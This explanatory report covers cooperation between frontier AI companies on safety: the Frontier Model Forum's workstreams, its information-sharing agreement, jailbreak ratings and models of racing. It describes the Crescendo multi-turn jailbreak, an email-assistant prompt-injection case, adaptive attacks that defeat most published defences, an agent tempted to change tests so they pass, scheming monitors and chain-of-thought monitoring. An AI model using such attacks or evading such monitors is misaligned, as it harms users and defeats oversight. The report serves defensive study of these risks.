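# Safety cooperation between rival frontier AI companies: what they agree to share, test and set jointly

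## Why would rival AI companies work together on safety?

Frontier AI companies build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Safety cooperation is the work these rivals do together to keep their models from causing serious harm. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit they fund and use to exchange safety information and write common guidance. Organised cooperation began in July 2023, and by late 2026 it included proposals for outside audits and for limits on how fast anyone builds more capable models.

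The companies compete for customers, staff and investment. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites valuations in the billions and ever larger pay packages. Meta hired one engineer away from Apple with an offer that Bloomberg put above $200 million. But Microsoft has a large stake in a rival, OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in another, Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese frontier developers are not members of the FMF.

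### Safety, security and some working terms

Safety is about harm that a model causes, either because someone misuses it or because it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Security is about people who steal a model or tamper with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes separate workstreams for the two. AI-Cyber deals with models that could help someone break into other people's computers, and AI Security deals with break-ins at the AI companies themselves. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, involves both, because the attacker manipulates the model (a security failure) to get help with something harmful (a safety failure).

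A dangerous capability is an ability that could lead to large-scale harm, such as giving useful advice on making a biological weapon. An evaluation is a test for such an ability, or for bad behaviour. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built with money from an FMF-backed fund, has 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, many with photographs. A high score suggests that the model could help a user solve problems that used to require an expert.

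Safeguards are meant to prevent people from misusing a model's abilities. They include training the model to refuse and using classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany a model to detect and block dangerous uses. Alignment is whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Filtering users' requests does little about a misaligned model, because it can cause harm even when no user is malicious.

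A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company commits to a procedure that combines these pieces. The company names a risk, sets a capability threshold, runs evaluations to see whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

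### One company's accident, everyone's loss

A bad enough accident at one AI company would also hurt its rivals. A major cyberattack run with one company's model, even one well short of catastrophe, would frighten its rivals' customers and probably lead to rules that bind every company.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in which a catastrophe at any one wipes out what all three stood to earn. Going faster improves a lab's odds of arriving first, and each lab considers only the threat to its own earnings. Each therefore goes faster than the three would choose together. In Gan's baseline, the labs take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint earnings would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe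 along the way from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then fitted the strength of the rivalry so that the labs would race at that speed. The model can therefore show only how much racing differs from a common rule if those assumptions hold. It also predicts that when one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

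Rival AI companies face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. OpenAI's charter includes an unusual commitment: if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. There may be easier remedies. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 specialists, thought industry could do "very easy things" to make the race less intense, such as sharing more information between competing developers.

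Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves with no outside authority. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities may run ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The further the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race at top speed, and at *g*(α − β) if both pace themselves to stay level with the threshold. Pacing lowers growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so it benefits the firms jointly only if racing carries a disaster rate higher than that. For example, if racing adds a hypothetical 10 per cent a year to profits and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing lowers growth by 5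 percentage points and is worthwhile once racing brings a disaster rate above 5 per cent a year.

Rival firms may not cooperate, though, even when they would all gain from it. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when risk is low, and only pacing is stable when risk is high. In between, either can hold, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason to let outsiders, even competitors, look at unreleased work.

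### Attackers who go from model to model

Jailbreaks give companies a more everyday reason to cooperate. Companies build their models in broadly similar ways, so a trick that works on one may well work on another, perhaps with small changes. An attacker blocked by one company can also try the next. FAR.AI, a research organisation that compares how much it costs to break the safeguards of leading models, says in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Warnings are very useful because companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

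Whether a company should tell a rival something depends on what the rival can do with it. In an invented example, a serious incident at company B would cost B $100 million and cost its rival, company A, $40 million through lost trust and new rules. A has made three discoveries and could share any of them with B.

| What A tells B | Fall in B's chance of an incident | Business that moves from A to B | Result for A | Result for B |
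|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on both companies' models | 8 points | 1 | 3.2 − 1 = **+2.2** | 8 + 1 = **+9** |
| A cheaper method of training a stronger model | none | 20 | **−20** | **+20** |
| A technique that makes a model safer and also more useful | 5 points | 5 | 2 − 5 = **−3** | 5 + 5 = **+10** |

A gains by warning B of the jailbreak, even if B gives nothing in return. A would lose by sharing the training method, so it doesn't. Sharing the safety technique would leave A 3 worse off, although the two companies together would gain 7. If B shares a comparable technique in return, the shifts in business cancel out and each company ends up 7 ahead. Both companies need to trust the terms of such a swap, which is one reason for rivals to have a standing agreement on what they share and how they may use it. The FMF's members have had one since March 2025.

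The result depends on the 40 that A loses if B has an accident. If customers switched to A instead of losing faith in AI products generally, A's loss would shrink and might turn into a gain, which would give A a selfish reason to withhold a warning. The case for voluntary warnings is strongest where accidents would discredit the whole industry.

### Reasons to hold back

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also makes companies cautious about sharing.

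Outsiders worry, conversely, that the companies will cooperate too closely. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Critics of a slowdown also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents' profits. These objections are stronger against an agreement to slow down, which restricts what the companies compete to supply, than against sharing jailbreak warnings, which barely affects competition for customers.

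The Brookings commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) gives two weaknesses of any voluntary safety code: it is only as good as its weakest link, and nobody enforces it. Companies that don't join can also benefit from members' work without taking the same precautions. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a US congressional committee about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The copy gains abilities but not the safeguards. Meserole is the FMF's executive director and represents companies that the practice harms, but the safety problem is real regardless of that interest.

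### Four kinds of cooperation

Felstead lists forms of direct collaboration, from testing one another's models to pooling computing power. They fall into four kinds, which differ in what a company has to give up.

| Kind | What the companies do | What a participant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Warn one another of jailbreaks, attackers, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Control over who knows its weak points |
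| Joint research and practice | Fund studies, build common tests, write guidance, pool resources for safety work | Money, staff time and some know-how |
| Testing each other's models | Run their own safety tests on a competitor's model | Access to the model, and the risk of an embarrassing result |
| Common rules | Adopt the same standards, accept the same audits, or slow down together | Freedom to set its own safeguards and its own pace |

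Rules on pace, like the other common rules, work only if rivals accept them together, but they require much more of the companies. Gan's model suggests why some people still advocate them. In the model, if every lab had to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety research but could otherwise race as before, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent. Coordinating the pace would reduce it to about 4 per cent. Both results depend heavily on Gan's starting assumptions, so the comparison is more reliable on the direction of the difference than on its size.

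### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) with four objectives, listed in Google's post *Frontier Model Forum*: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and support for uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The FMF's *Our mission* no longer includes the last objective. Its current mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of safety and security, and to help information flow between companies, governments, academics and civil society. The FMF has also narrowed its focus to severe risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. That excludes most of the issues the public argues about, from jobs to copyright.

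A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, covered only unreleased models. The current definition includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by some way and still qualify. The Forum says it chose the wider definition to bring in more companies that could help. Even so, the only companies added since the founding are Amazon and Meta. The Forum said at the time that they had to demonstrate that they build safety measures into their development process.

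The Frontier Model Forum is small, with revenue from members' fees of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the directors work on policy or public affairs. The forum has the US tax status of a trade association and says it does not lobby.

### From July 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the FMF.
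- **Late 2023:** the founders and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for outside research.
- **May 2024:** Amazon and Meta join the FMF.
- **March 2025:** the six members sign their information-sharing agreement.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests on each other's models.
- **February 2026:** the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks.
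- **September 2026:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities.
- **28 September 2026:** Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies plan their own standards body.
- **29 September 2026:** Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits and sets no limit on speed.
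- **November 2026:** the FMF releases a draft scale for rating jailbreaks across companies, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares to the scoring system for ordinary software flaws.
- **30 November 2026:** the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renew their calls for tighter rules, as Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports.
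- **3 December 2026:** the accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

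## Which safety topics do the companies research together?

The Frontier Model Forum does most of its research in workstreams, standing groups where specialists from the member companies work on one subject with outside experts. By 2026 it had five. AI-Bio, AI-Cyber and AI-Nuclear cover potential misuse of models, AI Security covers protecting the models, and Frontier Frameworks covers the documents in which companies set capability thresholds.

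In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had three workstreams on particular threats (biology, cyber and security) and a general one on safety evaluations. By June 2025 it listed Safety Frameworks in place of the general one, and by April 2026 it had added AI-Nuclear and renamed Safety Frameworks as Frontier Frameworks. The renamed workstream still covers both safety and security practices, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*.

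The Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Five of the briefs are about biological threats, more than about any other type of threat.

### AI-Bio

In the Frontier Model Forum's AI-Bio workstream, companies study how much a model could help someone create a biological threat, how to test for that, and which safeguards reduce the danger. Experts review the material before publication, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, because a careless paper could help an attacker.

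The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) addresses the same problem. Companies earn trust by publishing their test results, and other researchers need the details to check those results. But the details can also show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. The Forum recommends sorting the information into three tiers. The last column of the table applies the tiers to a hypothetical study of whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work.

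| Who may see it | What the Forum puts there | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, type of participants, main results, limitations | People with the model solved 40 per cent of the problems, and people without it 25 per cent |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, ways of getting the best performance out of the model | Which steps in making a weapon the problems stand for |
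| The developer and a few others who need to act, such as a security agency | Exploitable flaws in a particular model, training data, private datasets | The prompt that got past the safeguards |

Rival companies are in the middle tier. A study's results can change which tier an item belongs in. For example, a company would normally name the model it tested, but the Forum advises against this if the study found a flaw that could significantly increase biological risks. Developers can share details of a flaw more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

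Many of the experts the Forum consulted thought companies should publish how testers enhanced a model before measuring its abilities, since a half-hearted attempt can make the model look safer than it is. Too few agreed for the Forum to recommend this. Some also wanted companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to be able to check these claims, and companies have less to keep secret if the claims are true.

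A Forum brief lists the people who should hear about a specific flaw but does not mention competitors, even though some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Ten days after the brief came out, the Forum announced its agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* addressed a newer problem, the use of AI agents to run biological tools. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. Biological tools are specialised programs, often trained on genetic data, that predict or design biological features. They usually take expertise to run, but an agent could let novices use them, because it can choose the tool, prepare the input and explain the output. It could also help experts combine several tools into designs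 that they couldn't produce otherwise.

The Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because separate tests could miss what the combination can do. For example, testers could check whether an agent can use published papers to rebuild a tool that its makers have restricted. The Forum also warns against relying on safeguards inside each tool, since an agent may ignore them or switch them off. It suggests adding controls to the agent's model and the software around it, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

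### AI-Cyber

The Frontier Model Forum's AI-Cyber Workstream similarly aims to build a shared understanding of how models could help attackers, and how to measure and prevent that. In February 2026, the Forum reported that all six members' frameworks name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

Models' hacking skills are getting harder to measure. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Once the best models pass a test in full, it can't show whether the next one is more dangerous. He recommended harder tests based on realistic attacks, with tasks such as keeping access to a network after breaking in.

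The workstream's newest subject is how to compare jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a draft that scores jailbreaks on four scales, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores on each scale.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
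| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the last two measure how likely attackers are to use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score 0 on capability gain, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful. Companies should handle such jailbreaks through their ordinary procedures, starting with the most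 dangerous.

A company's ratings also depend on its rivals, because capability gain is relative to what is already available. If a competitor releases a model that gives the same help freely, a jailbreak of the better-protected model adds less and should get a lower score. The score would then be a poor measure of the company's own safeguards.

It's too early to say whether the ratings work, because the Forum still has to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system in the meantime. The system may owe a lot to one member, Anthropic, which published its own draft severity framework in July 2026. Anthropic worked on that draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted security specialists access to advanced cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware found the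 two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm a connection.

### AI-Nuclear

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* covers nuclear and radiological threats. Its first substantial output, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, came out in January 2026 after a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The participants asked whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian nuclear facility. They left out weapons design because AI companies can make little progress on it without classified information. In any case, an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material rather than a lack of knowledge.

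Nuclear operators protect their sites with several independent layers of security and keep details such as floor plans and transport schedules secret. A model could piece together some of these details from public information, perhaps planning documents, suppliers' brochures and job adverts. It might also help an attacker plan around the security or write convincing messages to deceive staff. None of this takes much nuclear physics, so a test of nuclear knowledge, modelled on the virology test, would miss most of the danger.

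The Forum recommends developing shared tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Nuclear specialists would describe credible attacks in general terms, and AI companies would measure whether their models help with such attacks. The Forum is less sure who should act on the results. AI companies could remove some information from their models or flag suspicious requests, but nuclear operators could also publish less. Testing the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing the models. The Forum treats the three dangers as theoretical and considers nuclear sites better protected against AI-related risks than biology or computer networks.

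### AI Security

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Security Workstream is about protecting the environments where companies train and run their models. Its publications cover basic security practices, the use of AI to defend computer systems, and adversarial distillation.

The Frontier Model Forum turned to agents in June 2026 with *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Developers, the businesses that deploy agents and the people who use them share responsibility for security because they all make choices about what an agent may do.

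Meserole described four layers to protect: the model, the software around it, the environment it runs in, and the outside tools it can use. Failures in the model and its surrounding software are hard to predict, but fixed rules on the environment and tools, such as blocking internet access, can limit the damage.

Meserole's most concrete advice is about data theft. The risk rises when one agent can see private data, read content from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside world. For example, an email assistant might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts to a stranger, and follow them. The theft fails if the assistant can't see the contracts, never reads the stranger's message, or can't send anything without approval. For riskier uses, Meserole suggests that no single agent should have all three abilities at once. The drawback is that an assistant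 that can't send email, for example, is less useful.

### Frontier Frameworks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum research how a company should decide that a model is too dangerous to release, or to develop further, without more safeguards. The Forum published a brief on these thresholds in February 2025, followed in June by *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. The June paper examines how members choose which risks their frameworks include and where to set the thresholds. The frameworks typically cover only a few harms that are both severe and irreversible.

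Members generally set the threshold at a capability that could enable serious harm if the company added no safeguards. This is practical because a company can test whether an unreleased model is able to help with an attack, while nobody can count the attacks it would cause. If the model reaches the threshold, the company may hold back release or further development until the safeguards are good enough.

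The Forum's guidance is weaker on exactly where companies should set their thresholds. It has mostly documented what its members already do, and two companies can follow the same procedure with very different thresholds.

### Alignment and loss of control

None of the five workstreams is about alignment or loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it cannot stop or correct. Chemical weapons also have no workstream of their own, although they are within the Forum's scope. The Forum does not explain either absence in its descriptions of the workstreams.

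One possible reason is that the members have fewer shared practices to write down. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum reported that developers typically test whether a model can help with CBRN weapons, carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or do AI research on its own. Only some also test whether it can deceive people or undermine their control. Competition may be another reason, since a company gives up more of its advantage by sharing an alignment technique that also makes a model more useful than by sharing a biology test.

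The Forum's July 2026 brief on biology discusses agents that run laboratory workflows with little human involvement, and the information-sharing agreement counts model autonomy among the capabilities of concern. The Forum also published a brief on reading models' written reasoning, a way to catch misbehaviour by the model itself.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, has received more than $10 million from the Forum's four founders and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* does not list Amazon or Meta as contributors.

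By August 2026 the fund had made two rounds of grants. The second funded work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (material that AI generates). It drew more than 100 proposals and gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects ranging from detecting engineered proteins to comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI.

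Some grants went to subjects that have no workstream. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. These "black box" monitors rely on what an agent visibly does, without access to the model's internals. The University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents use sanctions to regulate one another.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the money directly. The grantees are still outsiders, but the fund is less independent because the AI companies pay for the Forum. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. It has not said how much is left, but there may not be much, since Meserole told Congress that the Forum had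 allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations.

### Papers by staff of competing companies

Researchers at rival companies also write papers together without going through the Forum. The best-known example is about chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An agent asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might write that the fix is difficult and that it could change the tests instead. A person or another AI system that reads this can step in before the agent cheats.

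*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper on how far developers can rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought. It reports no new experiments. It concludes that this monitoring shows promise but may be fragile, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it. Its coauthors include Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

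In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned the argument into recommendations in a brief with the same title, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief explains that today's standard models cannot do long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. That makes it hard for a model to plan something complicated in secret, but it does not prevent harm that takes little reasoning.

Developers could easily lose this advantage. If they train a model to write reasoning that looks good, it may stop writing down what it is really doing. They might also adopt designs in which the model does its long reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. The Forum asks developers to avoid both where possible, to publish standard tests of how well the reasoning can be monitored, and to consider giving up a small gain in capability if it would make the reasoning much harder to read.

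A company that follows this last request could lose customers if its rivals don't do the same. The Forum's recommendations are voluntary, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure could end the practice.

The follow-up work has concentrated on measurement. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning works far better than watching only its actions and final answers, and that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. Most of the leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. This was OpenAI's own study, although it included a few models from other developers.

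A 2026 conference paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposes that companies publish four indicators. Two measure whether the model's reasoning reads naturally and whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The other two measure how much misbehaviour a monitor detects and how much the written reasoning helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four. The paper also proposes that companies let outside parties see the reasoning. The Forum does not go as far as recommending public release, because developers might then feel pressure to tidy up the reasoning for readers. Giving access only to a few outside evaluators would avoid most of that pressure.

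The companies also research defences against jailbreaks together. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, using both automated search and human testers. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those developers had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. A company that tests its safeguards only against attacks it already knows can therefore badly overrate them, which is a good reason to have a competitor's staff test them too.

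### What the topics have in common

Most of the shared work is about recognising danger, through tests, thresholds, ratings for jailbreaks and guidance on what to publish. A company can adopt a rival's biology test without learning how the rival trains its models. The Forum also publishes on safeguards, and its advice on written reasoning is about training and model design. In that advice, the Forum mostly asks companies to refrain from something, and it qualifies two of the requests with "all else equal". Companies can follow these requests without revealing their own methods.

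In its reporting tiers for biology, the Forum lets developers tell one another in detail how they tested a model, but advises them to keep private the training data that improved the model's scores. Its reasons include commercial secrecy as well as the risk of misuse.

The workstreams also concentrate on harm by malicious people, such as bomb-makers and hackers. The companies have little reason to disagree about these threats, and they can consult virologists, nuclear specialists and security agencies that have studied them for decades. Misbehaviour by the models themselves is harder to study across companies because much of the evidence is held inside each developer. When OpenAI compared its models' reasoning with that of outside models, it used three whose full reasoning it could access: an older Claude model from Anthropic and two models built on Chinese developers' work.

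## What do the companies agree to tell one another, and what may they do with it?

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after all six members had signed it. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the full text. Outsiders know what kinds of information it covers and how recipients may use them, but not, for example, what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

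### What members can share

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried out a simpler form of sharing, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found. Under the agreement, members can also exchange three categories of confidential material.

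| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Faults that undermine a frontier model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Efforts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
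| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy |

An adversarial input is designed to make a model go wrong, and data poisoning is tampering with the material a model learns from. A capability of concern can exist without a fault or an attacker. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in web browsers may be working just as its developer intended. Other developers would still want to know about it, because their own next models may be able to do the same.

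"Threats" is a narrower category than it sounds. If a chatbot helps a criminal with ransomware simply because he asked, the case probably fits better under capabilities of concern, since nobody has broken into the model or manipulated it. The Forum also limits sharing to key risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only makes a model swear is unlikely to qualify.

The Forum says it keeps the scope narrow because it wants to bring together the teams that work directly on these risks, and they would soon stop reading if most messages were irrelevant. A mandate that is too vague can also leave nobody responsible for acting on a particular kind of warning.

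Sharing is voluntary, so a company that signs the agreement can still keep quiet about an embarrassing flaw it finds.

### Nine permitted uses

A company that receives information under the agreement may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine of them in its May 2026 brief.

| Covered use | What a company may do with a rival's information |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems and build up intelligence on attackers |
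| Safe development of models | Adjust how it develops models for safety, for example by generating training data to close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design automated tests and exercises in which testers play the attacker |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations |
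| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

Most of the Forum's descriptions include a phrase such as "for safety and security purposes only", but those of safety research and safe development are looser. Safety research includes evaluating capabilities, which every AI company also does for commercial reasons. Safe development lets a company use a rival's information to train its own model, and the benefits may go beyond safety. For example, a model that learns to tell a routine security question from an attack also becomes more useful to paying security professionals.

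Limiting how companies use shared information can let them share more than limiting only what they send. Suppose company A discovers that its model can break into a test network if it splits the task into small steps and keeps notes on its progress. Company B should check whether its own model can do the same, but the method could also help B sell a better coding agent. If the only rule were about what A may send, A would have to either leave out the method, which would make the warning much less useful, or help a competitor improve its product. With a limit on use, A can send the method on the understanding that B's safety team will test with it and B's product team won't use it.

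The drawback is that limits on use are hard to enforce. A lawyer can read what A sends before it goes out, but A can't see what B does with it. B's engineers can't unlearn a useful trick, and if B's next coding agent keeps notes on its progress, A could hardly prove where the idea came from. The agreement restricts both what members send, through the three categories, and what they do with it, through the nine uses.

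### A jailbreak's route to a rival

Crescendo is a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually steers the conversation towards something the model would normally refuse. Microsoft found that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Business Standard's *AI jailbreak*. The table follows a hypothetical jailbreak of this type from company A, which discovers it, to company B.

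| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A's testers get its model to help plan an attack on a power grid | Invented |
| Decision | A chooses to warn the other members | The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary |
| Contents | A sends an explanation and the full series of prompts | The Forum says members may share both information and "artifacts" related to jailbreaks |
| Delivery | Safety engineers at the other five companies receive it through a confidential channel | The Forum describes the channel as secure and confidential; that all five receive every warning is an inference |
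| Testing | B tries the prompts on its own models | Covered uses: model evaluations, vulnerability assessments |
| Repair | B updates its classifiers and trains its model on variations of the prompts | Covered uses: safeguards, safe development |
| Search | B checks whether any of its users have tried the same thing | Probably covered as threat detection |

B needs the whole series of prompts because each question looks harmless by itself, and a filter that checks messages one at a time would let them all through. With the full conversation, B's engineers can work out where it became dangerous.

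B's sales staff presumably may not tell customers that A's model fell for the trick, since marketing isn't among the nine uses. The Forum has not said whether B must tell A what it found.

The Forum also has not said how soon A should send the warning. If A waits until it has repaired its own model, B's users may be exposed for weeks longer, but if A sends the warning at once, five competitors will have a working attack on a product that A is still selling. A company will take that risk only if it trusts the others to respect the limits on use and keep the prompts secure.

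### The first year

The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last example doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Members may have been sharing remedies as well as warnings, which would be more than the agreement's summary suggests.

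The Forum had also used the agreement to produce material on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a piece of malware spreads might come from a student, a security engineer or a criminal. The material includes guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. The Forum considers some of its tools too sensitive to publish but intends to share them with trusted organisations.

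In May 2026 the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements across its members, but it gave no examples. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies exchanged a dozen jailbreaks or several thousand, or whether one member supplied nearly all of them. They also can't tell how long a typical warning took to arrive, or whether anyone has misused one. The Forum hasn't explained who would investigate suspected misuse or what the penalty would be.

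Some secrecy is necessary, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the number of repairs that followed, without revealing how any jailbreak works. Until it does, the only evidence that the channel works comes from the Forum itself, which the six companies fund.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

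The Forum distinguishes sharing information from two other things that companies may do when something goes wrong.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Between whom | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually from a company to an authority | The company's own teams and those affected, with outside help if needed |
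| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

Incident reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a specific event. The Frontier Model Forum runs only a sharing channel, and it told a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST in May 2026 that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

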